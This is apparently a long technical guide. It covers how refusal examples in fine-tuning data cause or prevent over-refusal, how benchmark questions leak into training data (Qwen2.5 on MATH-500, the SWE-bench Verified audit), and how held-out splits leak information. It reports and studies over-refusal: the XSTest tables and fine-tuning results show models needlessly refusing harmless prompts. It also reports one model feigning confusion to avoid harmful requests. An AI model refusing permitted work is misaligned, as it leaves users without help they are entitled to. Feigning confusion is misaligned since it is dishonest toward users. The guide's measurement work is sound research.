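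| Llama 2 without a system prompt | 14.0 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 | 96.5 |
| Mistral 7B without a system prompt | 0.8 | 0.8 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 99.5 |

Röttger and colleagues attribute the needless refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to a word such as "kill" and ignores the rest of the sentence. They could not check this because the developers had not published the training data. They also warn that a good score proves little, because the prompts are short, in English and without earlier conversation.

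Newer models can start with much less over-refusal and still acquire it in fine-tuning. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), Qwen3-8B needlessly refused only 2% of the XSTest prompts before extra training. Fine-tuning on refusals of harmful political requests cut its average rate of unsafe responses from 26.3% to 0.1%, but raised over-refusal to 74%. In their search, Murray and colleagues also found needless refusals by the large commercial models GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

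### Stock sentences and single words

Refusals in training sets often open with a stock apology and then give reasons. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested which part causes over-refusal. They combined 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples with 1,024 general ones, rewrote the safety responses in several ways, and fine-tuned base models on each version. The table shows the percentage of prompts the fine-tuned models answered. The harmful prompts come from MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 malicious requests.

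| Safety responses in training | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless (XSTest) | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | Mistral 7B, harmless (XSTest) | Mistral 7B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reasons | 39 | 2 | 49 | 0 |
| Stock sentence only | 48 | 2 | 56 | 1 |
| Reasons only | 71 | 6 | 75 | 6 |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80 | 5 | 83 | 8 |

Dropping the stock sentence greatly reduced over-refusal. Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable, and the average rates of harmful compliance were almost equal on four sets of adversarial prompts. On the direct requests in the table, though, both models answered a few more harmful prompts.

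Uniform wording seems to be part of the cause. Using fifteen versions of the refusal sentence instead of one raised Llama's rate of harmless answers from 39% to 55%. Replacing the refusal sentence with "Thank you for asking!", which isn't a refusal, gave only 44%. If every safety response opens the same way, the first token determines whether the model gives a safety response or a normal answer, and any word in the prompt that tends to go with safety responses can trigger that opening.

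To test the effect of single words, Kim and Kim added the refusal sentence only to the roughly 51 responses whose prompts contained a chosen word. When that word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" prompts that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. It was 88% or 90% when they chose another word. The result for "money" is less convincing, because the share of harmless "money" prompts answered fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but also to 42% with each of the other four. Most of that fall therefore didn't depend on which word they chose. Each percentage comes from only 50 prompts.

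Giving reasons is also better for the person being refused. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), average satisfaction with infrequent refusals rose from 1.23 to 1.91 when they came with an explanation. If a response gives only reasons, it can be unclear whether the assistant has declined, so a sensible compromise may be to add a plain refusal after the reasons and vary its wording across examples. In Kim and Kim's tests, a refusal sentence at the end caused less over-refusal than one at the beginning.

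The other remedy is to include harmless neighbours, prompts that resemble the harmful ones but deserve an answer. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their data contained too few. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the idea by adding one harmless prompt, written in the style of a jailbreak, for every harmful one. An 8-billion-parameter model still refused 30–51% of such harmless prompts, down from 74–84%. The success rate of attacks rose slightly, from 2.1% to 5.1% in one version of the training and from 3.1% to 7.9% in another.

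### How refusals disappear by accident

Filters can remove refusals from a dataset unintentionally. A helpfulness filter scores responses by how well they do what the user asked, so a warranted refusal scores badly. Length filters can also remove refusals. Nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals on XSTest took the form "Sorry, but I can't assist with that," and a rule that discards responses of fewer than 20 words would delete all refusals in that form.

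Filters based on user approval are risky because people complain about correct refusals too. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on real conversations, using each user's next message as a rating of the previous answer. Before training, they used a language model to find warranted refusals that users had rated poorly, and corrected about 572 labels in a dataset of some 186,000 examples. With this step, their smaller reward model preferred a warranted refusal to a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without it.

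On harmless prompts, the reward model ranked the helpful answer higher in 97.0% of cases without the corrections but only 72.0% with them. Peng and colleagues do not discuss this drop. The corrected model still did better on average across the two kinds of prompt.

A dataset can also lose refusals while it is being written. In *Safety for Whom?*, the model wrote its own refusals for training. With one attempt per prompt, 8,009 prompts (19.88% of the pool) had no usable refusal and were dropped. Further treatment of difficult prompts reduced that number to 79. The model probably most needs training on the difficult prompts, so losing them is worse than losing a random fifth of the pool.

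Narrow task data usually contain no refusals. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals the model learned earlier, because no example reinforces them. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) finds this after training on maths, sentiment and code data, and treats it as a form of forgetting. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports the same for maths data in two other models, though refusals weakened less than after training on harmful data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) lists several earlier findings of this kind.

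The effect is sometimes slight. *Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on legal, cybersecurity and engineering data. The average success rate of three attacks rose from 18.8% to between 20.0% and 21.7%, and fine-tuning on general instructions raised it to 20.4%. The rates for individual attacks are all rounded multiples of 1.25%, which suggests 80 prompts per attack. The largest rise for any single attack would then be four prompts.

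### What the word "refusal" covers

A response can fall short of the user's request for several reasons. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) divides refusals into 16 categories, based partly on whether the model should not comply or cannot. It labels more than 8,600 examples from public post-training datasets and allows more than one label per example. Four broad kinds are enough for the shop.

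| Kind of response | The customer asks for | What would allow a full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing for safety | Another customer's home address | Nothing the customer could write |
| Declining for lack of knowledge | The date a discontinued kettle will return | A stock list with the date |
| Asking for missing information | A refund, without an order number | The order number |
| Partly complying | Refunds on three items, one bought too long ago | A longer refund period |

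If a developer labels all four "refusal" and then deletes half of them to make the model more helpful, the model may start to invent dates for the kettle. If the developer instead adds safety refusals to reach a target, the added examples don't train the model to ask for an order number.

The kinds can also be hard to tell apart in the data. Bianchi and colleagues found that MPT-7b-chat, an early open model, often responded to harmful requests by saying it did not understand and asking the user to rephrase. Such replies were common in one of its training sets. They avoid harm in the first turn but teach the model to feign confusion, and an auditor who counted them as requests for missing information would overlook the problem.

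The order in which a model learns the kinds of refusal can also matter. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), training first on safety refusals and then on refusals for lack of knowledge substantially reduced general ability and factual accuracy. The reverse order preserved both and still taught the two kinds of refusal.

Tests need the same distinctions. *RefusalBench* (2025) measures how often a model declines answerable questions and how often it answers unanswerable ones. On unanswerable questions, it counts a refusal as correct only if the model also identifies the right reason. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades responses on a five-point scale of refusal severity, from a direct answer through partial compliance to a complete shutdown. A yes-or-no label would not record the improvement when a model moves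 from shutting down to offering a safe alternative.

### Whether a fixed percentage is right

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) states that training data with about 5% refusal examples is often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts, citing Bianchi and colleagues. The 5% is close to Bianchi and colleagues' figure of 1,000 examples in 21,000, but their text does not give the 95% figure. Later researchers have used larger shares. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) included 200 safety examples in a set of 2,000, or 10%, and Kim and Kim used 256, or 20% of their set.

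The clearest evidence against a fixed percentage comes from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, who mixed safety examples into the data for seven narrow tasks. With 1% of randomly chosen safety examples, attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 59.23% of the time on average. With 1% of selected examples from the same collection, they succeeded 13.70% of the time. The researchers selected the examples in three steps:

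1. They averaged the model's internal representations of safe refusals, and separately those of harmful answers.
2. They scored any response by how much closer it was to the average refusal than to the average harmful answer.
3. For each candidate prompt, they compared the score of the dataset's safe response with that of the model's own response, and kept the prompts with the largest gaps.

The selected examples therefore teach refusals the model doesn't yet make. In a simpler comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave every safety example the same stock refusal. The examples protected the model better when they used prompts it had answered unsafely than when they used prompts it already refused. The comparison measured only harmful answers, so it doesn't show how much over-refusal the stock sentence caused.

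Kim and Kim's results are also evidence against a fixed percentage. They kept refusals at 20% of the training data, yet Llama answered between 39% and 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, depending on the wording of the training responses.

An overall percentage also doesn't measure how often refusals go with a particular cue. Suppose a set of 21,000 examples contains 1,000 refusals, and 40 of its prompts include the word "kill", 38 paired with refusals and two with answers. A model that relied on the word alone would refuse 95% of prompts with "kill". Adding 21,000 recipes halves the overall share of refusals, from 4.8% to 2.4%, but the share among "kill" prompts stays at 95%. Adding 36 harmless questions with "kill", each with a proper answer, lowers that share to 50% and hardly affects the overall one. Using the rest of the sentence then reduces the model's training loss much more.

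Developers can find a workable proportion by experiment. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) compared mixtures of 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples with 600 to 1,400 examples meant to reduce over-refusal, and found the best balance at 1,200 of each. This result comes from one method and its data, so another model or style of refusal could need a different mixture. Developers also can't simply copy the proportion of harmful requests they expect in use, because the earlier correction for changed frequencies assumes that requests of each kind still look like those in training.

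### Preserving refusals through filtering and training

A developer can prevent most accidental losses by treating refusals as a separate part of the data from the start:

1. Before any filtering, tag every response that declines, asks for information or complies only in part. Record which kind it is and whether the prompt warrants it.
2. Run each filter separately and report how many responses of each kind it removes.
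3. Restore the warranted ones, or replace those with poor wording.
4. Keep a fixed test set of prompts that warrant a refusal, each with a harmless neighbour, and never train on it.
5. Run this test before and after every training run, with the same system prompt and sampling settings.

Searching for phrases such as "I cannot" is a quick but unreliable way to find refusals. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, a phrase search found refusals in 7.5% of the answers from Mistral 7B without a system prompt, while human readers found full or partial refusals in 36%. The search also counted an answer about a dead hamster as a refusal because it began with "I'm sorry to hear". Language models can classify responses more flexibly but can miss partial refusals. GPT-4 labelled 5.6% of Llama 2's answers to the harmless prompts as partial refusals, while human readers labelled 21.6%. A developer can use a classifier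 for the first pass, but people should check a sample from each category, including responses that the classifier did not flag.

An invented example shows why the second step needs separate counts. Suppose the shop keeps only conversations that customers rated well.

| Kind of response | Before | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 9,400 | 470 | 5% |
| Refusing for safety | 200 | 140 | 70% |
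| Declining for lack of knowledge | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Asking for missing information | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Partly complying | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| All | 10,000 | 745 | 7% |

A log that recorded only the total would not show that the filter had removed most of the safety refusals. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports more detailed counts for a filter on test answers. The filter deleted answers with phrases such as "I cannot" and "I do not have", except in a test on disinformation, where a refusal counted as correct. For Llama 70B, it flagged 633 answers to medical questions before the warmth training and 50 afterwards. Readers can tell from these counts that the two sets of remaining answers covered somewhat different questions.

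Developers restoring refusals need not keep every one. They should remove a refusal to explain how to kill weeds, for example, or replace it with an answer. Some prompts in Tülu 3 taught the model to reject true claims about inventors, which shows why developers should check which harmless cases are missing before restoring a whole collection.

The test set should cover all four kinds. The paired prompts for lack of knowledge can be the kettle question with and without a stock list, and those for missing information can be the refund request with and without an order number. The set should include questions and instructions, and prompts from the new task as well as general ones. With 200 harmless prompts and an over-refusal rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so small changes in the rate may be due to chance. Reading the prompts on which the model changed its response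 is often more informative than comparing the rates.

If the model has begun to answer harmful requests, the developer can add refusals for the kinds of request it wrongly answers. If the model refuses more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones than it did before, the developer needs to add more examples of answering such requests, or make the refusals in the data more varied. The new examples should not copy the test prompts. If the developer uses the test to choose between mixtures, they need a second set of prompts, not used in that choice, for the final measurement.

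## Benchmark questions in the training data of Qwen2.5

Public benchmarks, the question sets developers use to compare models, are harder to keep out of training data than private test sets, because people post the questions and answers on web pages that are used to train models. A model trained on those pages can score well by reproducing memorized answers.

Qwen2.5, a family of open models that Alibaba released in 2024, seems to have been trained on benchmark questions. This came to light because of a strange result in reinforcement learning. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500 after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. MATH-500 consists of 500 competition problems from MATH, a 2021 dataset. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*,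 Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Qwen2.5 had memorized them.

### Completing a question from its opening

Wu and colleagues gave the model only the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each question. They then checked whether its continuation matched the missing words exactly and whether it reached the right answer.

One question asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question, about divisors.

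The table gives results in per cent. LiveMathBench is a newer set of maths problems, in a version from May 2025.

| Model | MATH-500: completes the question from 60% | MATH-500: right answer from 60% | MATH-500: right answer from the full question | LiveMathBench: completes the question from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 53.6 | 72.2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 30.8 | 67.6 | 0 |
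| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6 | 49.6 | 74.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.4 | 24.8 | 74.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0 |

The completion rates are stronger evidence than the answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered almost no questions correctly even when given the full text, so its 2.4% is not a useful comparison. Its chat version answered 43.6% of the full questions and 15.0% of the shortened ones, which suggests that a model can sometimes guess the answer from part of a question. Endings are also easier to guess when they are short. With 80% of each question visible, the base Llama model completed 10% of the questions from the 2025 AIME competition, which took place after the model's release.

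Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better on the 2024 AIME exam than on the 2025 exam, which is newer than the model. Over 16 attempts at each question, it answered 18.3% of the 2024 questions correctly when given the full text and 14.2% when given only the first 40%. On the 2025 exam, the figures were 6.9% and 0%. Each exam has only 30 questions and one may have been harder, but neither would explain how the model answered some of the 2024 questions from only 40% of the text.

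### How random rewards raised the score

If a coin toss decides the reward, right and wrong answers are equally likely to earn it, so training should not favour the right ones. Wu and colleagues offer two reasons why the score rose anyway.

The prompt format is one possible explanation for the gain from random rewards. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 50.6% of MATH-500 with its official chat template and 72.2% without it. The 21.6-point difference is about the size of the gain from random rewards, so much of that gain could come from the model getting used to the template and recovering a score it could already reach.

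The other is clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. A typical upper limit is 1.2 times the old probability. A token with probability 0.5 can therefore rise only to 0.6, but a token with probability 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, which it can never reach because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Wu and colleagues argue that this asymmetry gradually makes likely tokens more likely, whatever the reward. The benchmark score rises if those tokens spell out a remembered answer.

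To test rewards on problems that could not have leaked, they wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. They called the resulting set RandomCalculation and trained on 700 problems with 5 steps and, separately, 700 with 10. The answers have many decimals, so the correct reward gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(error, 1) − 0.5 × min(relative error, 1)

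If the right answer is 100 and the model gives 100.5, the reward is about 0.75. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when trained with this reward and overtook the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. The experiment supports this less firmly than they suggest, because RandomCalculation contains only long arithmetic. Training with random rewards might not raise scores there even if it brought out a real skill on competition problems.

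### Does leakage explain the whole gain?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both clipping and contamination as explanations for the gains from random rewards. In their Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved with clipping turned off. Random rewards also helped a Llama model trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, raising its MATH-500 accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% before the run became unstable. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, possibly contaminated too, did not improve in the same way. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit because most of their attempts are right, so random rewards do less damage.

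Their Llama model is a weak counterexample because, as they note, both its base model and R1 show contamination on MATH-500. Less damage also can't explain why a model gets better, only why it might not get worse.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that leakage is not the whole explanation. They used newly generated maths problems and checkpoints of OLMo 2. In one experiment, training with random rewards raised a checkpoint's accuracy from 13.5% to 80.0% in the best of 16 runs, though the average gain was only 4.5 points. In another, they replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Random tokens have no answers to recall, so training must have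 brought out an ability the model already had.

However, evidence from inside the model suggests that it memorised benchmark answers. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with incorrect rewards made the MATH-500 answers more probable but the full text less probable. In Llama and OLMo, both became less probable. Changing the strength of certain neurons in the Qwen model raised or lowered its performance on contaminated benchmarks. But Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include questions where training only fixed the answer's format.

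The completion test is good evidence that MATH-500 questions leaked, but it is unclear how much of the 21.4 points the leak explains. *Checking the Checkers* also calls the question open, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. It adds that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

### A false score and a recalled answer

Suppose 20% of a benchmark's questions have leaked, and a model solves 95% of those and 60% of the rest. Its reported score is

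0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 60% = 67%

If the leaked questions are no harder or easier than the others, the model's real score is 60%. A rival that solves 65% without having trained on any of the questions is better but ranks lower. Removing the leaked questions from the test would correct the score only if the developer finds them all. If half of them remain, the score is still too high, at 64%.

A separate harm is that the model may recall an answer instead of solving the problem, and deleting test questions does not prevent this. One MATH question asks for the remainder when you divide the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10 by 9. The answer is 1. A model that has memorised this answer may also give it when the divisor is 8, although the remainder is then 7.

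Either harm can occur without the other. A team that picks its training data by benchmark score can inflate that score even if the model has memorised no test answers, and a model can reproduce old answers to customers' questions that appear in no benchmark.

### Forms of leakage

| Form | Example | Would a search for shared wording in prompts find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | A test question in a collection of maths problems | Yes |
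| Rephrasing | The same programming task with a new description | Rarely |
| Translation | An English question in Arabic | No |
| Same template | The remainder on division by 8 instead of 9 | Often |
| Solution without the question | A bug fix in a public code repository | No |
| Test results used to choose data | Keeping whichever data mixture scores best | No |

The division example is a real pair from the MATH training and test sets. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) lists it among the near-matches that Qwen's developers removed from their training data. In another pair, a girl doubles her savings every day, and the problem is to find when the total first exceeds $2 in one version and $5 in the other. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) warns that translations can escape simple text searches and still inflate scores.

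The last form of contamination can't be detected by searching the training data for benchmark text. Lambert and colleagues chose Tülu 3's data mixture partly by its benchmark scores, but they kept a second group of benchmarks out of development.

### Searching for shared word sequences

Lambert and colleagues published the method they used to look for test questions in Tülu 3's training data:

1. Compare only the prompts, because models often write new responses to old prompts.
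2. Mark every token in a test question that belongs to a sequence of eight tokens also present in a given training example.
3. Count the question as overlapping with that example if more than 50% of its tokens have a mark.
4. Count a whole training collection as contaminated if its examples overlap with more than 2% of the questions in any benchmark.

They removed overlapping examples from the mixture as needed and published a list of the public datasets that exceeded the 2% limit.

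Two more questions from MATH show how the 50% rule works, counting words instead of tokens. One asks for how many values of n the decimal form of n/1400 terminates, and the other asks the same about n/1375. The first 17 of their 19 words are the same, an overlap of 89%, so the search would find the pair. But if two 15-word questions differ only in the eighth word, they share no eight-word sequence and their overlap is 0%.

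The 2% limit allows a small amount of leakage. On a benchmark of 500 questions, one collection can overlap with ten of them without counting as contaminated. With the solve rates from the earlier example, this overlap would add 0.7 points to the score. Several collections just under the limit could together add more.

Searching for longer sequences causes fewer false alarms but misses more copied questions. Qwen's developers searched for sequences of 13 tokens. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), which covers an earlier generation of models, found that most such matches in maths and code were false alarms, probably because many texts share common formulas. The developers therefore also required the longest common subsequence to exceed a ratio of 0.6. This subsequence is the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order. They applied this filter to the pre-training data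 of Qwen2.5-Math, with MATH as one of the targets. Judging by the completion test, many MATH questions still got through.

Small technical details can also leave gaps in a search for test entries. To save time, a search tool from Ai2 tests only one sequence every ten tokens by default. *Jais 3* (2026), on a set of Arabic-centred models, calculates that this setting could miss 7.61% of its test entries. If the shortest entry has 10 tokens and the tool looks for sequences of eight, only three starting positions fit (10 − 8 + 1), so the tool has to test at least every third token. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a later family of Ai2 models, reports that the first version of the tool failed on SQuAD, a reading test, because of a preprocessing error.

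### Semantic duplicates in open training data

A search for matching words misses most rephrasings. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) looks for them in the training data of Olmo 3. It defines a semantic duplicate as a training example that would teach a model enough to solve a test question, however different the wording. For example, one problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contain a function that does this with different code and comments.

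The researchers computed embeddings for all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pre-training data. For each test question, they took 100 of the closest matches in each dataset and had a language model judge whether they were duplicates. The model identified at least one duplicate for every MBPP task and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site.

Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the judge missed some duplicates and they did not check more distant matches. But the figures could also be too high. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. A stronger model reviewed the flagged pairs, but even if that cut the error rate to 1%, a question with no duplicates would have a 63% chance of at least one false match among 100 candidates. The share of CodeForces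 problems whose single closest match was a duplicate, 28.4%, is less vulnerable to this problem.

The filters that developers normally use each removed at most 6.5% of these duplicates. Together they removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) uses a search that also accepts similar words, and lists 36 suspected cases that only this search flagged. *AgentMath* (2025) instead removes the five training problems most similar to each test problem. This deletes five harmless examples if the test problem has no duplicates, and leaves some duplicates behind if it has more than five.

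To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half, whether the duplicates were exact or reworded. It did not rise on a related set of detective puzzles, although the model had scored close to chance on those from the start. With only 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples, the rate they estimated for real data, accuracy on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Their search had found no problems like MuSR in the real Olmo 3 data, so the experiment does not measure how much duplicates raised Olmo 3's own score.

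If duplicates of some questions raise the score on the others, deleting the leaked questions from the benchmark doesn't recover the true score. In the earlier example, the 60% on the remaining questions might also be inflated.

The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Ai2 had reported results on this benchmark and has since fixed the error. Exact copies are easy to find, but finding them all requires checking every dataset against every benchmark.

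### Testing the model instead of the data

Outsiders usually can't search the training data, but they can run a completion test on any model that continues raw text. A high completion rate is good evidence of leakage, but a low one is weaker evidence that there was none, because the test misses rephrasings, translations and solutions stored without their questions. Later training can also hide memorisation. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 questions, while the post-trained Qwen3-14B completed only 7.4%, so it makes sense to test the base model too if it is available.

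Comparing scores on old and new questions can reveal an inflated score even if the model never reproduces a question. If the new questions are equally hard, a drop from 67% on the old ones to 60% on the new ones suggests leakage. But equal difficulty is hard to guarantee, and a benchmark of 100 questions has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. Later models may also train on the new questions, and the next section covers tests limited to later dates.

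### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Leaked solutions and faulty tests can make each other worse. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on real bug reports and other issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The model changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. The original solutions are public, so a model can learn them from the projects' code without seeing the tasks.

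OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and recommended against using it in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and staff wanted to know whether the remaining tasks were too hard or faulty. They examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. OpenAI reports that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the other tasks, which the audit did not cover.

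The audit also found evidence that models had trained on the solutions. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini models reproduced some of the original fixes exactly. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required function names that the prompt did not mention. A good programmer would usually fail such a test, but a model that had memorised the original fix could pass it. Further gains near the top of the scale may therefore reflect better memorisation.

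OpenAI recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Whale Alert reports that models that scored about 70% on SWE-bench Verified scored about 23% on Pro's public tasks. Pro's tasks may be harder, so the drop does not measure contamination. Epoch AI's independent page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

### Repairing the score and the model

Before training, a developer should search every dataset at every stage, including the responses, for benchmark questions and remove any matches. After training, the developer can report the score with and without the flagged questions. The Qwen2 report made this comparison using a strict search for shared sequences and found that scores hardly changed. A small difference is only mildly reassuring, because the comparison cannot correct for rephrasings that the search missed.

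The developer can test whether the model recalls answers by changing a number in each question, both leaked and unleaked, so that the answer changes. Suppose the model solves 60% of the altered unleaked questions. If it also solves about 60% of the altered leaked ones, the leak mainly inflated the score. If it solves only 30% of the leaked ones and often gives the original answers, it has learned to recall those answers, and the developer needs to remove the leaked questions from the training data and retrain.

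## Held-out test sets separated by entity and by time

Developers usually make a held-out set, a collection of examples kept for testing, by picking records at random. Even if every test question stays private, the score can be too high when several records concern the same customer, or when the model trains on records later than the ones it has to predict.

Suppose each of the shop's customers has five support conversations, and a program puts each conversation in the test set with probability 0.1. For any test conversation, the chance that the customer's other four are also in the test set is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The other 99.99% of the time, the model has trained on at least one of them. With 1,000 customers, the test set would hold about 500 conversations, and the model would probably have trained on other conversations from every customer in it.

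A customer who writes five times about one broken kettle repeats the order number, the fault and often the shop's earlier decision. Suppose the model decides correctly in 90% of conversations with customers from its training data and in 70% of those with new customers. It would score 90% on a random test set. If 40% of the shop's future conversations are with new customers, the model will decide correctly in only 82% of future conversations.

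An entity-safe split keeps all the records of a person, company, document or other entity in the same set, either training or test. In a time-safe split, all test examples, and the facts they depend on, are later than everything in the training set.

### Shared information in civil-war prediction

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reports of flawed train-test separation and similar errors, which affected 294 papers in 17 fields. They then reanalysed research on predicting civil wars from data such as national income. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, which gives each input a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Some newer papers reported far better results from complex models such as random forests, which combine many decision trees.

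Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the twelve papers that had published complete code and data. Those four were the only ones that claimed an advantage for complex models.

Three of the four errors started with missing data. In the test set of Muchlinski and colleagues, over 95% of the values were missing. The team estimated them with a program that processed the training and test rows together, including the labels showing which rows were wars, so much of the model's input for a test case was partly derived from the answer. The estimates for peaceful cases also fell into narrow ranges, which a random forest can pick out but a logistic regression with one weight per input can't. Colaresi and Mahmood, and later Wang, reused a dataset that Muchlinski's team had filled in.

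An earlier version of the study, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), gives the scores before and after correction. Each score is the chance that a model ranks a random case of war above a random case of peace, so guessing at random would score about 0.5.

| Paper | Best complex model, reported | Best complex model, corrected | Best logistic regression, reported | Best logistic regression, corrected |
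|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The fourth paper, by Kaufman and colleagues, used inputs that stood in for the answer, such as another dataset's count of civil wars in progress. After correction, its best accuracy fell from 99.0% to 97.5%. A rule that repeats the previous year's outcome also scores 97.5%.

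Another weakness of Wang's test was that it shuffled the years, so models could train on later years and predict earlier ones. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained on the years before 1988 and tested on the rest, the score of the best complex model from the table fell from 0.82 to 0.77, while that of the best logistic regression fell only from 0.81 to 0.80.

None of the four errors came from having the same country in both the training and test sets. Kapoor and Narayanan treat shared entities as a separate problem. Their example is a study of tissue images that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, although its model had been trained on other images of the same patients. The civil-war papers show that separating the rows is not enough if a preparation step has already mixed their contents.

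A developer should therefore split the data before preparing it. If the shop made 19 copies of each escalated ticket and then split at random, almost every escalation in the test set would have a copy in training. Paraphrasing tickets with a language model before the split causes the same problem. The shop should also remove information that reveals the answer from the prompts, such as a clerk's closing note or a refund date field.

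### Forecasters tested on past events

Dates matter most when a model has to predict the future. The cleanest test uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, but researchers may have to wait months or years for the answers. They therefore usually run a backtest, in which the model answers as if at some past date and they already know the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes several ways those outcomes reach the model.

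The most obvious source of leakage is the model's own training data. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's knowledge supposedly ends, to warn users, not to guarantee a clean test. GPT-4o, which had an official cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When a system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it produced the correct date, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues concede that this may have been a guess, since October press reports had discussed a possible meeting. They recommend a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff. Only the release date is a firm limit, and a developer can still add later facts through the system prompt.

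Many forecasting systems also search the web, with a filter meant to exclude later pages. One search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. The ranking can reveal later events even if every page has the right date. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 ranked the city's Institute of Virology prominently, probably because the search engine had learned from searches made after the pandemic began. A fixed archive of dated pages, searched with an older or simpler ranking method, avoids much of this leakage but may find less.

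Hindsight can also affect the choice of questions. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a tester in 2025 can use the question only if she has already died. A model that knows the year of the test can therefore work out that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had shortcuts of this kind. Testers can avoid these shortcuts by using only questions for which every possible answer could have become known before the test.

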